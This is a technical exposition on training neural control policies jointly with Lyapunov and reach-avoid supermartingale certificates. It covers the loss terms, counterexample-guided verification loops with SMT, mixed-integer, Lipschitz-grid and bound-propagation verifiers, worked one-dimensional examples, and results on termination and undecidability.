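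Later methods deal with the problem more directly. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* requires both $V$ and its rate of decrease to be at least $\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert^2$, where $z$ is the state with each coordinate rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The zero function then has a positive loss at every state except the equilibrium. The method also subtracts each network's output at zero from its output at every state, so $V$ and the policy are exactly zero at the equilibrium whatever the weights are.

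Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, build positivity into the certificate as well. They study systems whose dynamics vary with a measured quantity, such as the mass of a rocket that is burning fuel. Their certificate has the form

$$V(x) = (q \cdot x)^2 + \epsilon\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where the vector $q$ is the output of a network. This is positive at every nonzero state for any weights, so the decrease condition is the only Lyapunov condition left in the loss. Each gradient step then updates the policy and the certificate through the same term.

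### The RASM loss

The loss that Žikelić and colleagues use has one term for each RASM condition that training has to enforce, plus a penalty on steepness:

$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\text{init}}(\phi) + L_{\text{unsafe}}(\phi) + L_{\text{dec}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\big(L_{\text{Lip}}(\theta) + L_{\text{Lip}}(\phi)\big).$$

Nonnegativity needs no term. The certificate network ends in a softplus function, $\log(1+e^y)$, which is always positive.

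The initial and safety terms measure the worst violation over their training sets $C_{\text{init}}$ and $C_{\text{unsafe}}$:

$$L_{\text{init}} = \max_{x \in C_{\text{init}}} \max(V(x) - 1,\, 0), \qquad L_{\text{unsafe}} = \max_{x \in C_{\text{unsafe}}} \max\Big(\tfrac{1}{1-p} - V(x),\, 0\Big).$$

A certificate equal to 1 everywhere would satisfy the initial condition, but for $p = 0.9$ its safety loss would be 9. The safety term therefore prevents the collapse to zero that the Lyapunov risk allows.

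The decrease term is an average over the training set $C_{\text{dec}}$ of states outside the target:

$$L_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{dec}}|} \sum_{x \in C_{\text{dec}}} \max\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(f(x,\pi(x),w_i)) - V(x) + \tau K,\; 0\Big).$$

The inner sum estimates the expected next value of $V$ from $N$ random draws of the noise. The margin $\tau K$ allows for the gaps between grid points, where $\tau$ is the mesh of the grid and $K$ is computed from the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. If the decrease condition holds at a grid point by a margin of $\tau K$, it also holds at every state within a distance $\tau$ of that point.

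Because the inner sum is an estimate, the loss can be positive for a valid pair and zero for an invalid one. Žikelić and colleagues prove that if a pair passes the verifier's check and both networks are below the steepness thresholds, the loss tends to zero as $N$ grows. For a finite $N$, only the verifier can determine whether the pair is valid.

The steepness penalty applies to each network separately. It bounds how much each layer can stretch distances, multiplies these bounds together, and penalises the product if it exceeds a threshold. Flatter networks make $K$ smaller, so the verifier can use a coarser grid.

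The implementation also includes an auxiliary term that pushes $V$ to reach its minimum inside the target, as every valid RASM does. Žikelić and colleagues found that this term sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from its goal during training.

The following table shows which network each term trains.

| Loss | Term | Trains the certificate | Trains the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov risk | Positive values | Yes | No |
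| Lyapunov risk | Falling along trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Lyapunov risk | Zero at the equilibrium | Yes | No |
| RASM loss | At most 1 on initial states | Yes | No |
| RASM loss | At least $\frac{1}{1-p}$ on unsafe states | Yes | No |
| RASM loss | Expected decrease | Yes | Yes |
| RASM loss | Steepness of the certificate | Yes | No |
| RASM loss | Steepness of the policy | No | Yes |
| RASM loss | Lowest value in the target (auxiliary) | Yes | No |

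Apart from the steepness penalty, then, the policy learns only from the decrease term. For a violating state $x$ with next state $x'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial V(x')}{\partial \theta} = \nabla V(x') \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

A gradient step changes the action so that $V$ is lower at the next state. The gradient passes through the dynamics, so the learner needs a differentiable model of the system. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) applies the same approach to a range of certificates, updating both networks by back-propagation from one loss.

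Joint training can therefore damage a good policy. The policy is trained to move the system downhill on the current certificate, so if that certificate has its lowest point in the wrong place, each update trains the policy to steer there. The auxiliary term in the RASM loss helps prevent this, as does fitting the certificate to the pretrained policy before updating the policy.

### Finding and returning counterexamples

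Minimising a loss of this kind rarely removes every violation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns certificates and controllers for stochastic differential equations, reports that after pretraining on sampled states, at least one sample still violated a constraint in every case study. A check of the whole state space could have found more violations.

A counterexample is a state that comes without a correct answer. The learner adds it to the training set and computes the violation there from the loss. Chang and colleagues use the solver dReal, which works to a small numerical tolerance and may return a state where the conditions in fact hold. They point out that such false alarms do not harm the proof, because the state becomes one more training sample and dReal still never misses a real violation.

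However, false alarms can waste training time. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) separates states that definitely violate a condition from grid cells where the computed bounds are too loose to tell. If the verifier finds only such inconclusive cells, it divides them into smaller ones and checks again without retraining. Once it finds a definite violation, it stops subdividing and sends all the failures to the learner.

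Žikelić and colleagues let their training sets grow from round to round, whereas *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* keeps a fixed-size store of counterexamples for each condition and replaces a random fraction of it each round. It also adds new random states in every epoch, which is one pass over the training data. A fixed-size store keeps the amount of computation in training steady, but it can lose an old counterexample, and the next candidate may then violate the condition at that state again.

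A single counterexample can also have very little influence on an average. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* starts one of its examples with 15,000 sampled states, so with plain gradient descent one added state would contribute about one part in 15,000 to the average. That method and Žikelić and colleagues both use the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps and so removes much of this effect. Finding many counterexamples at once also helps.

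*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* runs a search that takes little compute before each call to its solver, dReal. The search mainly uses projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that raises the loss, returning it to the domain if it leaves. In an example with the chaotic Lorenz system, each search takes 60 steps of size 0.04 in a cube of width 2. The learner retrains on any counterexamples the search finds, and dReal runs only when the search finds none. If dReal then fails on a small box of states, the method samples states around the box and adds those that violate the conditions to the training data.

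Niloy and colleagues use only the fast search. The first stage of their training stops when fewer than 1% of the states it finds violate the decrease condition and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing for 100 iterations. They then evaluate the controller and certificate empirically. The training is almost the same as in the full loop, but the resulting controller has been tested without being backed by a proof.

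The solver does not always take up most of the running time, at least on small systems. In the four tasks that Chang and colleagues timed, learning took about 13 to 180 times as long as falsification. For the two largest tasks, though, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

### A one-dimensional example

The system $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ on the interval from −1 to 1 is small enough to trace the loop by hand. Let the policy and the certificate each have one weight for positive states and another for negative ones:

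$$u = \begin{cases} -k_1 x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ k_2|x| & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad V(x) = \begin{cases} a\,x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ b\,|x| & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose pretraining has produced $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0.3$, with $a = b = 1$ and a margin of 0.1 in the decrease condition. Suppose also that the first training set contains only the states 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A positive state moves from $x$ to $0.5x$, so $V$ halves. It falls by 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 at the three samples, each more than the margin. The loss is therefore zero, and the learner leaves the parameters unchanged.

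The verifier also checks negative states, where the policy pushes too weakly. From $x = -1$ the action is 0.3 and the next state is −1.2, so $V$ rises from 1 to 1.2. This state is a counterexample, so the loop adds it to the training set.

If the policy stays fixed, each step from a negative state multiplies the distance from zero by 1.2, so $V$ rises from $b|x|$ to $1.2b|x|$. This happens for every positive $b$, so no choice of $b$ repairs the certificate. No Lyapunov function of any shape exists for this policy, because every negative state moves away from zero.

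Gradient descent on $b$ still appears to make progress. The violation at $x = -1$, including the margin, is $0.2b + 0.1$, which starts at 0.3. Its slope with respect to $b$ is 0.2, so each step of size 0.5 lowers $b$ by 0.1. After ten steps, $b$ is zero and the loss has dropped from 0.3 to 0.1, but the system is as unstable as before. The loss dropped only because lowering $b$ flattened the certificate, which reduced its rise to zero.

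Now let both networks train. With $k_2$ free, the state −1 moves to $-(1.5 - k_2)$, and the violation is

$$L = b(1.5 - k_2) - b + 0.1 = b(0.5 - k_2) + 0.1.$$

The two slopes are $\partial L/\partial b = 0.5 - k_2 = 0.2$ and $\partial L/\partial k_2 = -b = -1$. The loss is five times as sensitive to the policy as to the certificate. One step of size 0.5 gives

$$b = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.9, \qquad k_2 = 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

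The other three samples already meet the condition, so $a$ and $k_1$ do not change. Negative states now move from $x$ to $0.7x$, which lowers $V$ from $0.9|x|$ to $0.63|x|$, a fall of $0.27|x|$. The decrease condition now holds at every nonzero state in the interval.

A step of size 3 would be too large. It would give $k_2 = 3.3$ and $b = 0.4$, and the state −1 would jump past zero to 1.8. $V$ would then rise from 0.4 to 1.8, which is worse than before training.

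Training only the policy would also have been enough, because $V(x) = |x|$ is a valid certificate for any policy that brings the state closer to zero at each step. In higher dimensions this shortcut often fails. A pendulum swinging away from upright keeps moving outwards for a while even as a good policy slows it down, so distance from the target is not a valid certificate. A valid $V$ has to combine angle and speed in a way that suits the policy.

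### The margin near the equilibrium

The repaired pair proves stability, but it still fails the check with the fixed margin of 0.1. On the negative side, $V$ falls by $0.27|x|$, which is less than 0.1 when $|x|$ is below about 0.37. On the positive side, it falls by $0.5x$, which is less than 0.1 when $x$ is below 0.2. More training can shrink the region where the check fails by making $V$ steeper, but it cannot remove it, because a fall of 0.1 would make $V$ negative at any state where $V$ is below 0.1.

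A RASM avoids this difficulty because its target is a region where the decrease condition does not apply. If the target in the toy system were the interval from −0.4 to 0.4, $V$ would fall by at least 0.108 at every state outside it. Methods for stability at a single point either scale the margin or leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Li and colleagues require $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$, which makes the margin proportional to $V(x)$. In the toy system each step multiplies $V$ by 0.7 or 0.5, so the condition holds at every state with $\kappa = 0.3$. Niloy and colleagues use a margin proportional to the squared distance from the equilibrium, as does *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*. Both kinds of margin are zero at the equilibrium.

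Chang and colleagues instead exclude a small ball, which they define as having a radius of 0.5 during training. They repeated the final check with a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other three tasks. They argue that disturbances inside a ball this small are physically insignificant.

A scaled margin makes the condition satisfiable near the equilibrium, but a solver may still be unable to confirm it. dReal computes an interval that contains every value of $V$ on a small box of states, and close to the equilibrium this interval includes zero. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* therefore excludes a ball around the equilibrium too, and checks it separately. The method approximates the closed loop near the equilibrium by a linear system and finds a quadratic Lyapunov function for that system. It then computes how large the ball can be before the curvature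 of the true dynamics might outweigh the linear part. If the excluded ball is larger than that, the method resumes training the controller and certificate.

For the Lorenz system, the excluded ball had a radius of 0.1 and the computed limit was about 0.83. For a magnetic levitation system, the figures were 0.04 and 0.062. The method uses the largest curvature found at densely sampled states, but the curvature could be larger elsewhere, so this part of the argument is not a proof. The Lorenz result would still hold if the true curvature were about eight times the sampled value, and the levitation result if it were only about one and a half times.

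### Repairing weakly trained policies

Žikelić and colleagues ran a larger experiment similar to the toy example. They pretrained policies for their three tasks with 20 iterations of PPO instead of 100. Then they ran the loop twice on each policy, once training only the certificate and once training both networks. The table gives the highest probability of success that the verifier proved and the number of rounds of the loop.

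| Task | Certificate only | Certificate and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | Failed (10 rounds) | 96.7% (4 rounds) |
| Collision avoidance | Failed (9 rounds) | 80.9% (3 rounds) |
| Inverted pendulum | Failed (7 rounds) | Failed (7 rounds) |

On two of the tasks, the runs with a fixed policy failed, while those with a trainable policy produced a proof in less than half as many rounds. The most natural explanation, as in the toy example, is that the weak policies had no certificate at the required probability until training changed them. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the fixed-policy runs timed out after three hours. A valid certificate may have existed but been too hard to find in that time, and a small change to the policy may have made it easier to find.

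With the full 100 iterations of pretraining, the same method had proved 93.3% on the two-dimensional system and 90.4% on collision avoidance. Less pretraining gave a lower figure on one task and a higher one on the other. There is no obvious reason why less pretraining should help, so the higher figure probably reflects chance variation between runs or the particular thresholds tried. Differences of a few percentage points in these tables are weak evidence of a real effect.

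Žikelić and colleagues conclude from the pendulum results that the loop needs a decent starting policy. With 100 iterations of pretraining, the same loop had proved 92.1% on the pendulum. Their conclusion fits how the policy learns, since the decrease term can only improve the policy relative to a certificate that the learner is still fitting to that policy.

They also conclude that reinforcement learning with a task-specific reward is not enough to give a policy with guarantees, and that the policy needs correction inside the loop. The evidence for this is weaker, because a run of 20 iterations stops well before their exploration noise, the randomness that PPO adds to actions during training, finishes shrinking at iteration 50. The experiment shows that the loop can correct some undertrained policies, but not how often a fully trained policy would need correcting.

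## How a verifier checks every state

When a verifier checks a condition over a whole region, it may prove that the condition holds at every state, find a state that violates it, or stop without an answer because time ran out or its bounds were too loose. The neural network verifier that Li and colleagues describe, alpha-beta-CROWN, labels these outcomes "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

The loop ends when the verifier proves the certificate valid. If the verifier finds a real violation, that violation must go back to the learner, because more checking can't remove it. If the result is undecided, it usually makes more sense to check the same networks with more computation than to retrain them, because retraining might discard a certificate that is already valid.

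*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* calls the definite violations described earlier "hard" and the inconclusive ones "soft". Suppose $V$ must be at most 1 on the initial states, and the verifier computes an upper bound of 1.05 for one cell. If $V$ equals 1.02 at the centre of the cell and the centre is an initial state, the violation is hard, and splitting the cell cannot remove it. If $V$ equals 0.97 there, the violation is soft, and the verifier splits the cell. For the decrease condition, it uses the size of the shortfall to choose how small to make the new cells. It doesn't have to recheck cells that have passed unless the networks change.

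Most verifiers for neural certificates use one of four methods, which differ in what they assume about the system and in how they go wrong. The system from the training example, $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$, shows most of these differences. With the policy $u = -x$, each step halves the state. The verifier must prove that the certificate $V(x) = |x|$ decreases in one step from every state between 0.4 and 1. The true decrease is $0.5x$, which is at least 0.2 on this interval.

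### Constraint solving with a tolerance

dReal, the solver that several of the methods above rely on, belongs to a family called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. These programs search for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Here the question for the solver is whether there is a state between 0.4 and 1 at which $V$ does not fall.

dReal works on boxes of states and uses interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each part of a formula from the ranges of its inputs. On the box from 0.4 to 1, the present value of $V$ lies between 0.4 and 1 and the next value between 0.2 and 0.5. The fall is therefore at least $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which does not settle the question. The calculation pairs the lowest present value with the highest next value, although these belong to different states. Cutting the box at 0.7 solves the problem. The fall is then at least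 0.05 on the left half and 0.2 on the right half, and the proof is complete.

In general, no algorithm can settle such questions exactly when the formulas may contain functions like sine. dReal therefore works with a tolerance $\delta$, and gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" is a proof that no violation exists.
- "$\delta$-satisfiable" means that a violation exists if one loosens every inequality in the formula by $\delta$.

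On a bounded region, the solver always reaches one of these answers if it has enough time, a guarantee called delta-completeness. The second answer can be a false alarm, such as when $V$ falls by less than $\delta$ at the returned state. Evaluating the condition at that state usually shows whether the violation is real.

This method assumes very little about the functions involved, which may include sines, exponentials and smooth activation functions, but it is slow. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) points out that dReal uses only the values of functions, not their slopes, and runs only on ordinary processors. According to *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), SMT solvers perform poorly when the policy, the dynamics and the certificate are nested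 in one formula, and methods based on them have produced only simple controllers.

### Mixed-integer programming

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, make the check exact by restricting the functions. A ReLU neuron outputs $w = \max(y, 0)$, which consists of two straight pieces. If its input $y$ always lies between $y_{\text{lo}} < 0$ and $y_{\text{up}} > 0$, four linear inequalities and one variable $\beta$ that is either 0 or 1 describe it exactly:

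$$w \ge y, \qquad w \ge 0, \qquad w \le y_{\text{up}}\,\beta, \qquad w \le y - y_{\text{lo}}(1-\beta).$$

The second and third inequalities force $w$ to be 0 when $\beta = 0$, and the first and fourth force $w$ to equal $y$ when $\beta = 1$. Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLUs, which have a small but nonzero slope for negative inputs, and the encoding is almost the same. Writing every neuron this way turns the whole closed loop into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that has good commercial solvers.

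The verifier then looks for the state in a region $\mathcal{B}$ that violates the decrease condition most:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \; V(g(x)) - (1-\kappa)V(x).$$

This expression is zero at the equilibrium, so a maximum of zero proves the condition, up to the numerical precision of the solver. If the maximum is positive, the state that attains it is the worst counterexample in the region, and the solver usually finds other violating states during the search. In the example above, the largest value of $V(g(x)) - V(x)$ between 0.4 and 1 is exactly −0.2, so there is no false alarm.

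The learner can also train on the exact maximum itself. Dai and colleagues add the counterexamples to a training set in one version of their method and reduce the maximum directly in another. In the second version, once the solver has found the worst state, they hold the zeros and ones fixed and differentiate the remaining linear equations with respect to the networks' weights.

The main assumption is that everything is piecewise linear, including the dynamics. A real robot's dynamics are not, so Dai and colleagues first train another network to approximate its equations of motion. The check is exact, but it applies to that network rather than to the original equations. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, this network had a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$, against about $10^{-6}$ in their other examples, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When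 they simulated this quadrotor with the original equations, the Lyapunov function sometimes rose, although the quadrotor always reached its goal.

The other limit is computing time. Each neuron adds a zero-or-one variable, so a hundred neurons allow about $10^{30}$ combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

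### A grid with a Lipschitz margin

The margin $\tau K$ in the RASM loss comes from the grid check that Žikelić and colleagues use for noisy systems. $K$ depends on the Lipschitz constants $L_f$ of the dynamics, $L_\pi$ of the policy and $L_V$ of the certificate. Distances are sums of absolute coordinate differences, and the grid has mesh $\tau$, meaning every state $x$ lies within $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde x$.

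Moving from $\tilde x$ to $x$ has the following effects:

1. The action changes by at most $L_\pi \tau$, so the state and the action together change by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$.
2. For the same draw of the noise, the next state changes by at most $L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$.
3. The value of $V$ at the next state changes by at most $L_V L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$. This holds for every draw, so it also holds for the average.
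4. The present value $V(x)$ may be lower than $V(\tilde x)$ by up to $L_V\tau$.

The expected fall is the present value minus the average next value. Between $\tilde x$ and $x$ it can shrink by at most the sum of the last two changes, which is $\tau K$ with

$$K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

If the expected fall exceeds $\tau K$ at every grid point, it is therefore positive at every state in between. Because there are finitely many grid points, the smallest amount by which the fall exceeds $\tau K$ at any of them is positive, and this amount serves as the fixed $\epsilon$ that a RASM needs.

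To try this on the example, add noise of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability, and let the target be the states within 0.4 of zero. Outside the target the two draws cancel on average, so the expected fall is still $0.5|x|$. The dynamics $1.5x + u + w$ have $L_f = 1.5$, and both the policy and the certificate have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so

$$K = 1 \times \big(1.5 \times (1 + 1) + 1\big) = 4.$$

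With a mesh of 0.06, the fall at each grid point must exceed 0.24. At the point 0.4 it is only 0.2, so the check fails there even though the certificate is valid, which makes this a soft violation. With a mesh of 0.04, the fall must exceed 0.16, and it does at every grid point. Checking eight points on each side of zero, from 0.4 to 0.96 in steps of 0.08, proves the condition for every state outside the target up to a distance of 1. The check guarantees a fall of at least $0.2 - 0.16 = 0.04$, while the true fall is always at least 0.2.

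The margin is much larger than necessary because Lipschitz constants ignore direction. When $x$ rises by 1, the dynamics alone would raise the next state by 1.5, but the policy lowers it by 1, for a net change of 0.5. The formula adds the sizes of such changes as if they never cancelled. The true fall changes by only 0.5 for each unit of distance, an eighth of what $K$ allows for. This kind of verifier can therefore reject valid certificates or need a much finer grid than the problem requires, but it does not accept invalid certificates as long as the constants are correct. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the user supplies $L_f$, and a value that is too low would invalidate the proof.

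*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* reduces the waste by computing the lowest value of $V$ over each cell with interval arithmetic, which makes step 4 of the derivation unnecessary and removes the final "+1" from $K$. It also uses separate Lipschitz constants for the state and the action, which lowers $L_f(L_\pi+1)$ from 3 to 2.5 in the example above.

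The paper's largest change is to how it bounds the Lipschitz constants of the networks themselves. Computing a network's smallest valid constant is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound. The simplest is the layer-by-layer product from the steepness penalty, which can be too high because the input that one layer stretches most may have little effect on the next layer. The paper weights each neuron by its effect on later layers, and also uses the fact that a ReLU is the average of a straight line and an absolute value. For a small example network, the simple product gives 10, the weights reduce this to 6, and both techniques together give 4, which is the exact value. On the networks from the paper's experiments, the method took 0.2 seconds, while a more precise tool usually needed over 100 seconds to find a better bound. Speed matters because a typical run needs new constants 3 to 10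 times.

### Bounding an average over the noise

The grid check needs the average of $V$ at the next state, and no formula gives this average when $V$ and the policy are networks. The learner estimates it from random draws, but a proof needs an upper bound that is certain to hold. Žikelić and colleagues get one by splitting the set of possible noise values into cells. For each cell $C$ they bound the highest value that $V$ can take at the next state, and then weight these bounds by the probability of each cell:

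$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big] \;\le\; \sum_{C} \mathbb{P}(w \in C)\, \sup_{w \in C} V(f(x,\pi(x),w)).$$

(The version in the appendix to their paper weights every cell by the volume of the largest one, which is certain to be valid only if the noise density never exceeds 1.)

Consider a closed loop that halves the state and adds noise between −1 and 1, with a density that peaks at zero and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. Let $V(x) = x^2$ and start from $x = 2$, where $V$ is 4. The next state is $1 + w$, and cells of equal width give these bounds on the average of its square:

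| Number of noise cells | Upper bound on the average next value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1.44 |
| Exact average | 1.17 |

With a single cell, the verifier must use the worst noise draw and cannot prove any fall, but with four cells it can prove a fall of 2.25. Four cells along each axis makes 16 cells for two-dimensional noise and 64 for three-dimensional noise, and the verifier repeats the calculation at every grid point.

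The sum has finitely many terms only if the noise is divided into finitely many cells, and each cell needs a finite bound. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* assumes that the noise is bounded. Žikelić and colleagues also allow unbounded noise if its components are independent. They replace each component by its cumulative probability, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and divide that interval into cells.

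### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

Interval arithmetic needed a split in the first example because it lost track of the fact that the present and next values of $V$ depend on the same state. alpha-beta-CROWN keeps much of this information by computing bounds that are linear functions of the state instead of fixed numbers. Li and colleagues treat the entire condition, including the policy, the dynamics and the certificate, as one chain of simple operations. The verifier encloses each operation between two linear functions over the range of its inputs. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each operation by its lower or upper line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the state $x$ remains:

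$$F(x) \ge a \cdot x + b \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}.$$

Here $F$ is the quantity that must be positive. The right-hand side is lowest at a corner of the box, so a single formula gives its minimum. The whole pass takes about as much computation as one gradient.

In the example, $V(x) = |x|$ is a small network, $\max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$. For $x$ between 0.4 and 1, the input to each ReLU keeps the same sign, so each ReLU is linear there and the enclosure is exact. The verifier therefore computes the fall as $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$ and proves in one pass that it is at least 0.2.

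The enclosure is loose where a ReLU's input can have either sign. For an input between −1 and 1, the best upper line is $0.5y + 0.5$, which is 0.5 too high at zero. On the box from −1 to 1, one pass over the example gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the fall, whose true minimum is zero. If the verifier cuts the box at zero, the enclosure is exact on both halves. Branch-and-bound repeatedly discards every box whose bound is conclusive, cuts the others in two, and computes bounds for the halves. Li and colleagues often cut along the axis where the slope $|a_i|$ times the width of the box is largest, since that axis contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

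This approach works for any operation that has linear bounds, including sines, products and most activation functions, so it can use the real equations of motion. Its bounds can be as loose as a grid's, but it needs small boxes only where the condition is nearly violated, whereas a uniform grid uses the same cell size everywhere. When it fails, it usually returns "unknown" because the time limit expired with some boxes still undecided.

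Those boxes tend to collect around the equilibrium, where the required fall in $V$ shrinks to zero. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium. Li and colleagues' example code accepts any violation below $10^{-6}$. With their setting of $\kappa = 0.1$, the verifier can miss a failure of $V$ to fall only where $V$ is below $10^{-5}$. This is harmless for most purposes but weakens the statement proved.

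A verifier may need fewer boxes if it uses more information about the functions. If it uses only the range of a function's values, halving a box roughly halves the error in its bound. If it also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature, halving the box cuts the error to about a quarter. Wei and colleagues therefore build certificates from networks whose second and third derivatives have known limits, and use these limits in their own branch-and-bound verifier for continuous-time systems. They accept that such networks can represent fewer functions.

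### Gradient search as a falsifier

All four methods are slower than searching for a violation. The projected gradient search described earlier needs only gradients and runs well on a GPU. Any violating state it finds is a real counterexample, and evaluating the condition there confirms it. If it finds none, the condition may still fail somewhere, because the search moves each starting state only to a nearby local maximum of the violation and may miss a higher one.

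As printed, the search that Yang and colleagues use climbs the training loss, which is zero wherever the condition holds. If the search starts at a state that satisfies the condition by a clear margin, it has no slope to follow. Li and colleagues suggest climbing the margin of the condition itself, which usually has a slope even at states that satisfy the condition.

alpha-beta-CROWN runs such a search first. If the search finds nothing, it tries a single pass of bound propagation over the whole region, and only then starts branch-and-bound. It also repeats the search inside the smaller boxes, where violations are easier to find. This order makes sense because one violating state is enough to refute a certificate, while a proof has to cover the whole region.

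The same reasoning explains why many methods use only gradient search during training. Violations are common in the early rounds, and gradient search finds plenty of them quickly. Checking the rest of the region at that stage is largely wasted effort, because the next gradient step changes both networks. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) combines a mixed-integer verifier with approximate gradient-based checks during training. Yang and colleagues don't run the complete verifier until training has finished. One check of their hardest system took 8.9 hours, so running it in every round would have been impractical. They report that the counterexamples from gradient search were enough to guide training on every system they tried, including a quadrotor that estimates its state from a distance sensor.

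The networks may pass every search for counterexamples and still fail the final check. To reduce this risk, the learner can train on the verifier's bounds, which are differentiable, as in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). Another option is to certify a smaller region with the same networks.

### Verifying only the states that matter

Most verifiers accept only simple regions such as boxes, but the set that a Lyapunov function certifies has a curved boundary that depends on $V$ itself. Earlier methods therefore proved the decrease condition over an entire box $\mathcal{B}$, then took the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside it. The condition had to hold even at states outside the final set. In the corners of the box, for example, a drone might be both steeply tilted and moving fast, and a policy with limited thrust may be unable to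 recover, in which case no certificate can satisfy the condition over the whole box.

Yang and colleagues instead verify the single condition given earlier for regions of attraction, which includes the level $\rho$ of the sublevel set. Every state in the box must either have $V(x) \ge \rho$, or satisfy the decrease condition and stay in the box at the next step. If a lower bound shows that $V$ is at least $\rho$ throughout a small box, the verifier can discard that small box without analyzing the policy or the dynamics. It needs the decrease condition only for small boxes that reach into the sublevel set. Small boxes that straddle the boundary are harder to verify because each alternative may fail somewhere inside them. The verifier has to keep splitting these unless $V$ also decreases from one step to the next at states just outside the sublevel set.

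The certified set can also be larger, because the region where $V$ is below $\rho$ no longer has to fit inside the box. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which each step shrinks the state by a tenth, $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and the box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The two-step method certifies the circle of radius 1, which has an area of about 3.14. Under the new condition, $\rho$ can be above 2, the value of $V$ at the corners, so the certified set is the whole box, which has an area of 4.

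When this condition is used as a training loss, the learner can remove violations by shrinking the certified set instead of improving the policy, because a violating state stops counting as soon as $V$ there rises above $\rho$. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues add a second term that penalises the networks when chosen states that the policy should stabilise fall outside the set.

After training, they search for the largest level $\rho$ at which the verifier can prove the condition. If the condition holds at one level, it also holds at every lower level, so they can find the limit by repeatedly halving the interval between a level that passes and one that fails. Even if the final check fails at the level used in training, this search can still produce a proof for a smaller region. An undecided check counts as a failure, so the reported region may be smaller than the one the certificate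 supports.

Yang and colleagues applied the new condition to networks that an earlier method had already trained, to separate its effect from that of their training. For a pendulum and for a vehicle following a path, it certified larger regions with the same policy and the same Lyapunov function. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, training with the old condition never produced a candidate worth verifying, because gradient search kept finding counterexamples. When they trained with the new condition, they obtained a policy and a certificate that passed the complete check.

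## Whether the loop is guaranteed to end

A sound verifier ensures that the loop never returns an invalid pair, but not that the loop returns anything at all. Three properties need separate names here:

- Soundness: every pair the loop accepts is valid.
- Termination: the loop always stops after finitely many rounds.
- Completeness: if a valid pair exists, the loop finds one.

A program that immediately answers "Unknown" is sound and terminates, but it is useless. A time limit guarantees termination in the same trivial way, and Žikelić and colleagues use one to end their loop. A program could instead go through every network with rational weights and verify each one. It would eventually find a valid pair if there is one that tolerates slight changes in its weights and the verifier can settle every case. If no valid pair existed, the program would run forever.

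Training a neural controller and certificate together normally guarantees soundness but not termination. Even Abate and colleagues, who trained only a certificate for a system with a given controller, could not guarantee termination. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, attribute the problem to the parameters, which can take uncountably many values, so a loop can rule out candidates in every round and never run out of them. Their comparison of related methods lists no termination guarantee for Chang and colleagues' method either.

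### A limit on every method

For a fixed policy, no method can have all three properties in general. Korda (2021) proves in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that the stability of a linear system with a ReLU controller is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every such system. The proof uses a system whose next state is the network's output. The network multiplies the state by a matrix and clips each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. Earlier work had shown that stability is undecidable for such systems. After one step every state lies in a bounded cube, so restricting the problem to a bounded region does not make it decidable.

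Safety has the same problem. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) build a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a program and two whole-number counters, so running the controller repeatedly runs the program. An algorithm that could always tell whether the system reaches a given set of states could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

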